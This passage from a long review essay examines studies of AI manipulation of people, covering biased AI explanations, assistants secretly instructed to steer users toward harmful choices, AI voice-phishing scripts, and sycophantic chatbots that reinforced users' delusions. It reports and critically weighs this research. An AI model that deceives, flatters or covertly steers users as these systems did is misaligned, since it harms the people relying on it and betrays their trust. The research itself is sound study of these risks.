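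Players in the first game were not obviously irrational. They saw their square pay out more often, and a careful statistician with the same information might have preferred it too. Every reward they saw was real, but the adversary controlled which rewards they saw. In this respect the attack is more like the truthful but selective evening news than a flashing light. Through training, the adversary also learned to time the rewards well, based on how people tend to respond to wins and losses.

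That timing depended on knowing how the victim was likely to choose. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of against human data. It succeeded only 58% of the time against the model of human players, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data. An attacker would therefore need records of people much like the targets. Even the adversary trained on human data succeeded less often against real people (70%), who may have differed from those in the training data.

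These games are very different from attempts to change settled beliefs. The adversary controlled every reward, saw every choice in the first and third games, and acted on people who had no reason to care which square they pressed. A belief about who started a war doesn't rest on a hundred small rewards, and a person can defend it with reasons and the help of friends. The method may carry over to habits, such as how often someone opens an app, because an app that hands out points or likes has some of the adversary's powers. *Attractor Inversion*, a follow-up study, argues that the adversary changes the general pattern a player drifts towards, not just individual choices, and proposes a way to audit reward schedules for signs of steering.

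### Explanations that make wrong answers look right

People increasingly make decisions with AI systems that give advice and explain it. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) applied a loop like Dezfouli's to those explanations. Participants judged, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI system gave its own answer and showed how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had supposedly counted towards it.

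Li and Yin recorded how 272 people used AI advice and fitted a model that predicted their decisions with 65–79% accuracy. They then searched for explanations that would push people into biased decisions, such as predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white ones would not. The AI's answer had to stay the same, and the altered explanation still had to support it. People who saw these explanations made significantly less fair decisions and generally noticed nothing wrong. The same method improved people's decisions in most of the tasks when it was used to help them.

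This is closer to real life than pressing squares, because courts and lenders use automated advice. But the participants were online workers making 15 quick judgements about strangers. They had no earlier opinion of them and no way to find out how the AI had really weighed the facts.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used written explanations and tested whether they could keep people's trust in an answer that was wrong. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. The answer was right 10 times and wrong 30 times. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what their rating was based on. The measure of success was the trust gap:

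ΔT = average trust in wrong answers − average trust in right answers

The gap is average trust in wrong answers minus average trust in right ones, so a gap near zero means that people trust a well-explained error as much as a correct answer. When participants said they had relied on the explanation, which happened about 65% of the time, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap of −0.06. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76, a gap of −1.29.

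The first result is less alarming than it looks. People who spot an error will tend to credit their own knowledge, so the group that relied on the explanation is mostly people who didn't spot one. Across all the questions, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones, so they had some discernment, though it was weak. Fan and colleagues also measured only how much people said they trusted an answer, not what they would have done with it.

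Trust varied with the difficulty and subject of the question. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 versus 4.98), and the gap was similar in politics and history (3.71 versus 5.00). On hard questions, and in medicine and health, they trusted wrong answers slightly more. An explanation could therefore convince people of an error mainly where they knew little about the question.

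The most successful explanations sounded like a calm expert citing studies and statistics. Flattery and sympathy generally did worse. This fits findings from political conversations, where facts persuaded better than several well-known psychological tactics. The expert style also makes the attack hard to classify, because the reader follows the meaning and weighs the evidence, as she would with ordinary persuasion, but the evidence is bad. The attack exploits her habit of taking a professional tone and a citation as signs that someone has checked the claims.

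### Assistants with a hidden goal

A conversation gives a manipulator more opportunities, since the program can answer objections as they come up. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an assistant built on GPT-4o. Some asked it about purchases and others about emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. For a fitness tracker, the harmful options included a product that didn't exist and a cheap one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again.

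One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had the hidden goal of steering people toward a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| Participants' decisions | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
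| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the first row. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal, so the difference is either 33 or about 27 points. Either difference is much larger than the shifts in the political experiments.

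However, the study had no group without an assistant, so it compares good advice with bad advice and can't show how people would have chosen alone. Bad advice still worked worryingly well. Most participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful, including 87% of those who discussed purchases with the assistant that had only a hidden goal.

The list of tactics didn't lead more people to switch to harmful options. With the list, people's ratings of the options changed more for purchases and less for emotional problems. The list may also have made the assistant's ulterior motive easier to notice. Among people who discussed purchases, 29% of those who had the third version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those who had the second. Manipulative cues made no detectable difference in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments either. In both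 studies, most of the effect seems to have come from giving a fluent assistant the wrong goal.

Sabour and colleagues made the task easy for a manipulator. The products had no brands and the customer was imaginary, so participants had no brand loyalty and no money at stake. They also couldn't read a review elsewhere or ask a friend. The results probably apply to unfamiliar purchases that people make on an assistant's recommendation, which may become common. They are much weaker evidence about a voter's choice of party, because the voter has heard from many other advisers over the years.

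### Scam calls with AI voices

Telephone scams are a familiar cognitive attack, and AI can now make the calls. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults. Participants listened to recordings or read transcripts of scam calls and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The callers were leading AI voice systems or humans, and the calls covered five kinds of scam.

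Overall, 16.5% of participants were counted as complying, rising to 36% for calls about a relative in distress. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' summary of their findings, describes these 36% as people "who would or might fall for the scam". According to *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work*, a news report on the study, both percentages combine "yes" with "maybe". Only 6.5% said "yes" to the fake relative with a cloned voice, and about 30% said "maybe".

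Even 6.5% would be enough for a criminal, and someone who hesitates may give in if the caller keeps talking. But 6.5% is a much weaker result than the headline figure suggests, and it doesn't show that the calls worked on most people. The survey may understate the risk, because participants were judging a call to somebody else and didn't feel the panic that makes such scams work. It may also overstate the risk, because people who say "yes" in a survey might still hang up before sending money.

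The cloned voice belonged to a researcher whom none of the participants knew. A call in the voice of a participant's own daughter would be a far harder test. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) points out that scammers can now combine a cloned familiar voice with a faked caller ID, so the call seems to come from a number the victim trusts.

Participants were very suspicious of the voices but poor at telling them apart. They identified AI callers as AI 70.3% of the time, which sounds good until one learns that they also called human callers AI about two-thirds of the time. The measure of discernment used earlier for Russian news headlines gives

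d′ = z(0.703) − z(0.667) ≈ 0.53 − 0.43 = 0.10

The Russians scored 0.57. Americans who had heard a lot about fake voices had become more distrustful in general but hardly any better at telling real from fake, much as people might after years of propaganda. People who often used AI tools did no better than people who had never used them.

Other studies show that people's ability to recognise AI voices depends heavily on the format. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), 82% of people who took live calls from an AI recognised it at once or after a few exchanges, often because of delays or a mechanical rhythm. By contrast, 22 listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) classified recorded scam calls correctly only 37.5% of the time, worse than chance. They took hesitations and breathing as signs of a human, and several mistook monotonous human speakers for machines.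 The voices have improved since 2024, but recordings also hide the delays of a live call, and Heiding and colleagues had edited out refusals and beeps.

Recognizing that the caller was a machine might not have helped much anyway. In the large survey, how human a voice sounded made no difference to compliance once the researchers had accounted for other ratings, such as the caller's persuasiveness. Each step up in rated persuasiveness multiplied the odds of compliance by 2.58, enough to raise a 10% chance to about 22%. This link may not be causal, because people who intend to comply will tend to rate the caller as persuasive. Still, the results suggest that people can know they are talking to a machine and go along with its story.

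Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation rather than new or "superhuman" techniques, though they don't rule out such techniques in future systems. They calculate that scam calls made by humans on American wages would lose money, while calls made by several AI systems would make a profit. According to the news report, however, scam compounds in South-East Asia pay far less and have made money for years. The scripts exploit old weaknesses, mainly fear for a relative and respect for authority.

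### The claim about "clown attacks"

Some people on AI safety forums believe much stronger attacks already exist. Their best-known example is the "clown attack", which makes an idea repellent by associating it with people of low status. For example, a government that wants nobody to investigate a laboratory accident could make cranks the most visible people talking about it, so that respectable people avoid the subject for fear of looking like cranks. Proponents of this theory think the human brain is highly vulnerable to such attacks, that governments probably use them deliberately, and that companies with enough data on behaviour could find many more such weaknesses by automated trial and error.

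The weakness is plausible. People care what others think of them, and most can remember keeping quiet about an opinion because of who else held it. In Shirikov's experiment with logos, a headline's apparent source had a small effect on whether people believed it.

The proponents support the rest of the claim with weak anecdotes. One is the theory that Covid escaped from a laboratory, which many commentators treated as a fringe belief in 2020. But the supposed attack lasted only months before respectable scientists and newspapers were discussing the theory openly. Another is Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, which major newspapers covered at length and often favourably. Critics on the same forums reply that most clowns are genuine, that low-status people have spoiled good causes throughout history, and that nobody has produced evidence of an unusually powerful effect.

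Proponents answer that a covert attack would look exactly like ordinary foolishness. If so, seeing foolish people defend an idea is no evidence of an attack. One critic disputed the claim that an exploit could seize control of a mind as it can a computer, comparing human weaknesses to a taste for junk food, which makes people eat somewhat more but doesn't put anyone else in charge of them. A defender replied that religions, parties and nations already have a hold on most people's minds, and that known techniques can ruin lives or make people act against their own interests without exploiting any hidden vulnerability. They can, but usually through years of upbringing and community rather than a single trick that the victim never notices.

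The clown attack would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give the same argument to randomly chosen groups, attribute it to a respected advocate for one group and a ridiculous one for another, and name no advocate for a third. They could measure what people believe in private as well as what they will say in public, because lowering an idea's status could silence people without changing their minds, as fear of the police does in the surveys of Russians. No known experiment has shown that a ridiculous advocate can stop nearly everyone from considering an idea.

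## Long contact with chatbots and the people most easily moved

Most experiments with AI persuaders consist of a single conversation of about fifteen minutes, but many people talk to the same chatbot for months. Long contact could matter a good deal, as it did for the Beijing students who read foreign newspapers. The evidence on long contact is weaker than the evidence on single conversations, but it suggests that most people who talk to a chatbot repeatedly keep their opinions, while a small number come to believe things that wreck their lives.

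### What changes over months

People usually trust a chatbot more as they use it. Someone whose chatbot has helped with her tax return and a row with her landlord will probably check its next answer less carefully. That is reasonable if the next question is also about tax, but a good record on tax is poor evidence that the chatbot will be right about whether her neighbours are spying on her.

A chatbot that remembers past conversations may learn which friend a user has fallen out with and what keeps her awake, which is far more than the questionnaires in the British experiments could reveal.

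Chatbots also tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* describes a study in *Science* in which AI systems endorsed users' behaviour 49% more than humans did. Users seem to like this. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed almost 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports that users gave higher ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs or actions. A company that trains its models on such ratings risks teaching them to flatter.

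Unlike the persuaders in the political experiments, a sycophantic chatbot has no position of its own and pushes people further in whatever direction they were already going. This isn't a cognitive attack, because nobody has chosen a weakness to exploit. But an attacker who controlled the chatbot could have it agree with someone for months and then exploit their trust with a single request, much as the selfish adversary did in the trust game.

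Friends and relatives normally correct some of a person's stranger ideas, but they can't if she stops sharing those ideas with them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes a typical path into delusion in which a person starts with harmless everyday use of a chatbot and slowly drifts as it affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs that nobody else hears about.

### Four weekly conversations

In spring 2025, the Talk2AI project had 770 Italian adults talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report the study in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. They randomly assigned each person to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each person discussed either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics for the whole month. The participant and the chatbot each wrote ten messages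 per session, and early on the participant could choose ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?"

After each session, participants rated how strong their initial arguments were and how much the conversation had changed their views, both on scales up to 100. They also rated how human the chatbot seemed and divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

People who started out convinced mostly stayed convinced. Their answers to these questions typically moved by about 10 points from week to week. Participants were more willing to say that the chatbot had changed their views than to rate their own original arguments as weak. They may have found the chatbot's arguments good and kept their opinions anyway.

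Those who reported more change tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. They also had a higher "need for cognition", meaning they enjoyed hard thinking. Gullibility doesn't easily explain that trait. People who enjoy thinking may take more interest in a good argument, in which case their response was ordinary persuasion.

The word "only" in the title goes beyond the data. Carrillo and colleagues found that reported change rose with traits such as trust, but they did not find a level of trust below which nobody reported change. Their best statistical model explained 34% of the variation in reported change, and its typical error was 25 points on a 100-point scale, far too large to identify the people a chatbot would persuade. A second analysis explained 17% of the variation from people's characteristics and the content of the conversations, and 55% when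 it also allowed for each person's stable tendency to report more or less change. Some people therefore reported consistently more change than others, for reasons the questionnaires mostly did not measure. One reason may be that some people tend to give higher ratings on slider scales.

The study also had no control group of people who didn't talk to a chatbot about their topic, so it can't show how much of the change the chatbots caused. Carrillo and colleagues treat the ratings as people's sense of having been influenced, more than as a measure of lasting change. Only 814 of the original 2,545 participants completed all four sessions, and people who disliked chatbots may have dropped out. A safer claim than the one in the paper's title is that Italians who trust AI more say it changes their minds more.

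### Persuasion that nobody asked for

The chatbots in most persuasion experiments had instructions to persuade. Chatbots in everyday use usually have no such instructions, but their answers may still push people towards a view. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for this effect in simulated conversations. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. Language models played users with 15 styles, such as arguing or venting, and five models answered them. The researchers generated 6,000 conversations, including a comparison set in which they told the models to persuade.

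Chatbots that had not been told to persuade used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies to Reddit posts, compared with about 63% of popular human replies to the same posts. The chatbots mostly used logical argument, which appeared in 69% of their replies and 23% of the human ones. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

The near-100% figure is less sinister than it sounds, because the list of techniques included logic, evidence and encouragement. Someone explaining why a boiler needs servicing would probably count as a persuader. Poungpeth and colleagues also counted techniques and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, which was impossible because the users were simulated.

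They found that 53% of replies in conversations about mental health contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall, and that flattery and affirmation were also more common. Such replies are often kind, and sometimes they are what the person needs, but they are dangerous when she says she is receiving messages from the dead. Alibaba's Qwen3 relied more on affirmation and positive emotion, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence, so two people with the same troubles could get quite different replies.

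### Delusions after long use

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. According to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, she had worked on language models. Her brother had died three years earlier, and she hoped the chatbot could bring him back in digital form. She had also been sleeping badly. The chatbot told her "You're not crazy" and "You're at the edge of something."

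Newspapers call such cases "AI psychosis", which isn't a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead because nobody has established that chatbots cause the illness.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm to mental health. Raters judged that 55% involved delusions, most often grandiose ones, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 32%. The median length of use, where reported, was 12 months. Only 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness and 6% an earlier psychosis. This suggests that many of the people had been well, although some reports may have left out an earlier illness. Reports of harm also can't show how common such harm is among all users.

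*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Jared Moore and others, examines the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain some 391,000 messages, about 20,000 per person, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so a minority of very long ones made up much of the text. Around half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ideas for faster-than-light travel. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, according to Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*.

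Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people to ask whether the chatbots had influenced the users or merely echoed them. Their model predicts whether a user's next message will endorse a delusion:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here p is the probability that the user's message endorses a delusion, and α sets the starting level. The variable z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is that of the user's own. Each new delusional message raises the corresponding z, which then fades from turn to turn. The two βs measure how strongly these influences push the user. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

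For a typical user in the sample, α was −2.98, which gives a probability of about 5%. The chatbot's β was 1.25, so one delusional message from the chatbot, at full strength, would raise the probability to about 15%. Half of that effect faded in less than one turn, but the effects of messages that came close together added up. Users had a much stronger immediate effect on chatbots than chatbots had on users, though it faded faster. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages. Users tended to start the sudden increases in delusion, which the chatbots then sustained.

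When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the logs significantly worse. This is evidence against the idea that the chatbots only echoed what users would have written anyway, but it doesn't prove that they caused the delusions. A man who is becoming manic will write stranger messages an hour later whatever the chatbot says, and the chatbot's echo of his first messages will seem to predict the later ones. An experiment could settle this, but it would mean deliberately encouraging people's delusions, which would be unethical.

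### Cause or selection

People who are becoming psychotic may be especially likely to spend all night with a chatbot. If so, heavy use and delusions would be correlated even if chatbots were harmless.

Medical records help somewhat to separate the two explanations. Psychiatrists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care since December 2022. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 patients, or 0.013%. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. People also had delusions about earlier technologies such as radio and television, so a delusion about ChatGPT is not by itself evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it.

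Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes 28 cases linked to chatbot use. Psychiatrists judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of them. In only three cases did it seem to have triggered symptoms in someone who had been healthy. The psychiatrists based these judgements on doctors' notes and used a rating system that had not been clinically validated.

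However, 61% of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without recorded use. One explanation is that chatbots cause a first episode or make it happen sooner. Another, from Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, is that people in the early stages of psychosis find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers", which chatbots always provide. Kommersant also reports that the 28 had no more hospital stays, suicide attempts or psychiatric prescriptions than the other patients. This doesn't show that they were healthy beforehand, because the other patients also had psychosis.

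Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released the notably sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing fits with sycophancy causing harm, but far more people were also using chatbots by then.

The Vanderbilt figure probably undercounts cases. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers found patients by searching for words such as "ChatGPT", so they missed anyone whose doctor never asked about chatbots or never wrote down the answer. A Danish team's search of nearly 54,000 patients' records has the same problem. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* says that the team found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened eating disorders. BGR emphasizes the finding that chatbots relieved loneliness in only 32 patients, but psychiatrists seldom record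 when a patient feels less lonely.

Some clinicians doubt that AI psychosis is widespread. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, expected a wave of cases after reading the news, but Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that the wave never reached his clinic.

On this evidence, chatbots probably make some developing illnesses worse and only rarely start one in a healthy person, but how often they do either is unclear. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and that outside researchers found later models less likely to reinforce delusions. If sycophancy was an important cause, new cases per user should fall. But safer models have not removed the problem. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* found that all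 three versions of ChatGPT tested, including GPT-5, often responded inappropriately or only partly appropriately to psychotic statements.

### How averages hide the harm

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, and in one week it seriously distorts the beliefs of 0.05% of them. This invented rate amounts to 500,000 people. If each of them moved 60 points on a 100-point scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.03 points, which no ordinary persuasion experiment could detect. About two-thirds of studies as large as Talk2AI would include no affected people.

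Use is also uneven. OpenAI says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but that a small group, less than 2% of them, chats for more than three hours at a stretch (The Indian Express, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). We can't infer what happens in those long sessions from the average.

The published rates count quite different things:

| Source | What it counted | Rate |
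|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT in a given week | 0.15% |
| Anthropic study, reported by Futurism | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality | about 0.08% |
| Vanderbilt study, reported by Psychiatric News | Mental health patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use, over more than three years | 0.013% |

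The rates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) appear to be the latest per-user rates that an AI company has published. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new safeguards for risks that emerge over several conversations, but gives no new rate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the 2025 rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million signs of strong attachment.

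These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and some people who have them will use chatbots. OpenAI also warns that a system sensitive enough to find such rare conversations will flag some harmless ones. A weekly rate is also hard to turn into a yearly total. In the invented example, the same 500,000 people might be affected every week, or a different 500,000 each week, for a total of 26 million in a year.

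### Will the harm spread?

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt writes in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026) that AI already persuades people about politics, draws some into delusions and helps criminals impersonate others. Many of the victims today are children, old people or people with a mental illness, but Steinhardt expects more and more people to become vulnerable as the systems improve, and in the worst case everyone. He adds that governments, advertisers and AI developers all have reasons to exploit such weaknesses.

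He points out that some victims were not obviously vulnerable. An employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25.6 million to scammers who had impersonated the firm's finance chief and other colleagues on a video call. This is good evidence that a competent adult can fall for a convincing fake, but we can learn little from it about long contact with chatbots, because the employee trusted his colleagues and had no relationship with a chatbot.

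Whether Steinhardt is right about delusions depends largely on whether vulnerable people are at the far end of a continuous range or form a separate group. Suppose that susceptibility follows a bell curve and that today's chatbots affect the most susceptible 0.05% of people. The threshold for being affected is then about 3.3 standard deviations above average. If better systems lowered it by one standard deviation, they would affect about 1.1% of people, or 22 times as many. But if only people with a particular illness are at risk, better systems might harm them more severely without affecting anyone else.

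Talk2AI's results look more like a continuous range than the Vanderbilt cases do, since reported change rose with ordinary traits such as trust, whereas most of the Vanderbilt patients already had symptoms and may be a separate group. The two studies measured very different things, so both could be right. Steinhardt's forecast would then be more plausible for everyday opinions and purchases than for psychosis. Newer chatbots also seem to reinforce delusions less than GPT-4o did, despite being more capable, so the harm depends on what companies train their systems to do as well as on how capable they are.

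One reader of Steinhardt's post replied that the trouble comes from people's need for validation, citing a man who stopped spending four hours a day on ChatGPT once he was no longer anxious about his love life. This suggests that the chatbot wasn't the whole cause and that vulnerability comes and goes. Most people are lonely, bereaved or short of sleep at some point, so more people must be at risk at some time in their lives than are at risk in any given week.

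Other readers objected that people have never fully controlled their own beliefs, because friends, teachers and advertisers have always shaped them. They also objected that Steinhardt had combined several problems that need different defences. For example, a better payment procedure could help prevent fraud by a fake finance director on a video call, but it would not help someone whose chatbot tells him he is a prophet.

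Steinhardt also wants researchers to measure the long-term effects of AI on people, partly with simulated users. A critic warned that a simulation good enough to show how AI affects people would also show how to manipulate them. One reply was that an unscrupulous company could already experiment on its real users.

A safer experiment would pay randomly chosen people to stop using chatbots for a while, as economists have done with Facebook, and compare them with people who carried on. This would separate cause from selection without encouraging anyone's delusions. But if giving up chatbots halved the rate of psychotic symptoms from 0.07% to 0.035%, researchers would need about 69,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. One reader thought researchers should start soon, because in a few years it may be hard to find people who can avoid AI at all.

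## How people resist persuasion, and whether resistance can be taught

A persuasive message can fail at several points. The recipient may not pay attention, may find that it clashes with what she already believes, or may distrust its source. She may realise that someone is trying to persuade her and think of counterarguments. Even if the message convinces her, she may forget it within a week.

Several weak obstacles can add up to strong resistance. A message with an 80% chance of getting past each of six independent obstacles would get past all of them only 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. A persuader who raised each chance to 90% would succeed 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time, about twice as often, so small improvements could make a large difference. These figures are only illustrative, because real obstacles aren't independent. For example, someone who distrusts a source will also argue with it more.

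A defence is most useful if it still works after persuaders adapt to it and leaves people able to accept true messages.

### Attention and existing beliefs

Most advertisements fail because nobody looks at them. Inattention protects people much less against a chatbot, because the user usually started the conversation and wants to read the answer. Inattention can also make people easier to mislead, since someone who is half-reading may never ask whether a claim is true.

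People on social media often seem to share false news without considering whether it is true. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes experiments in which people first rated the accuracy of a single nonpolitical headline. They then shared relatively less false news about politics and Covid, so some of them could evidently tell it was false once they thought about it. Pennycook and Rand, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that such prompts improved the quality of the news people shared.

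An accuracy prompt doesn't tell anyone what to disbelieve, so it is less likely than a warning to cause general distrust. But it can only help people who are able to judge a claim when they try. A persuader could get around it by choosing claims the audience can't check, or by making more claims than anyone has time to check, as the chatbots in the British experiments did.

People who do pay attention compare a message with what they already think. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues treat this as part of "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms that protect people from being misinformed by others. Some check what a message says, and others check who is saying it. Sperber and his colleagues argue that humans could hardly have come to rely so heavily on what others tell them without such protection.

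Checking a message against existing beliefs works well when those beliefs are true. A chemist will quickly reject a miracle cure, but Putin's supporters used the same check to reject true reports about him. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults made choices about personal dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read an AI's response to their reasoning. Participants became more confident when the AI agreed with them. When it disagreed, their confidence did not fall significantly, but they saw the AI as more machine-like and worse at understanding emotions.

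An adaptive persuader would therefore probably begin by agreeing with something the person already believes. It could then change her views a little at a time, so that no single message clashes badly with what she currently thinks. People who gradually developed delusions while talking with a sycophantic chatbot followed a similar path, although nobody had planned it.

### Labels that identify AI

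Lawmakers have proposed labeling AI-generated content, partly in the hope that people will read it more critically. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four unfamiliar policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

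Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.9 to 0.8). The difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.1 points. About 95% of participants who saw the label believed it, so they had noticed it. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, so there is no sign that they made people more discerning or more distrustful.

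Older participants may have been an exception, because the AI label reduced the message's effect on them by about 3 points compared with the human label. The results might also differ for messages in another style, because the researchers had asked for evidence and expert endorsements, and people may find that kind of message credible whoever writes it.

Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more open to an opposing view when told it came from AI. Participants considered AI better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. That last belief is wrong about a chatbot instructed to persuade, and the chatbot could exploit it just by saying truthfully that it is a machine.

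Labels also depend on the sender's cooperation. The EU's AI Act requires people who deploy AI-generated content to label it, but someone running a covert influence operation would have reason not to.

### Warnings about persuasion

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people learn over time how persuaders work and use this "persuasion knowledge" to cope with them. A shopper who knows why a salesman shows her the most expensive sofa first can correct for the tactic's effect. Most people have decades of practice with salesmen but only a few years with chatbots.

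A short warning can make up for some of that inexperience. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to chatbots that tried to change their political views. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

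In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined answers to four opinion questions with a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some of them also learned which side the chatbot would argue for.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37–59%), though this was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The percentage may understate how much persuasion the warnings prevented. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, and because the chatbots mostly argued against people's initial opinions, this drift would be counted as persuasion. Warnings wouldn't stop the drift, so the change the chatbots caused may have fallen by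 more than half.

The warnings may have worked by provoking reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. A teenager forbidden to see a film may want to see it more, and a person who learns that a chatbot is meant to change her mind may hold her view more firmly. But if reactance were the main reason, we might expect the warning that revealed the chatbot's exact aim to work considerably better than the general one. It reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning, and the difference was not significant.

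Reactance would be a poor basis for a defence. It is a response to pressure, which honest people also apply. A persuader can avoid provoking it by asking questions and letting the listener draw the conclusion. A persuader can also turn it against someone else by claiming that the authorities don't want people to know something.

The warnings barely affected people's overall trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100, a difference small enough to be chance. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people became more discerning. Warned people might also reject good evidence from an honest chatbot. The experiments didn't test this, because all the chatbots were instructed to persuade, on issues where both sides had reasonable arguments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed conspiracy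 theories talked to GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by about 20%. A warning that halved every chatbot's influence would reduce that fall to about 10%.

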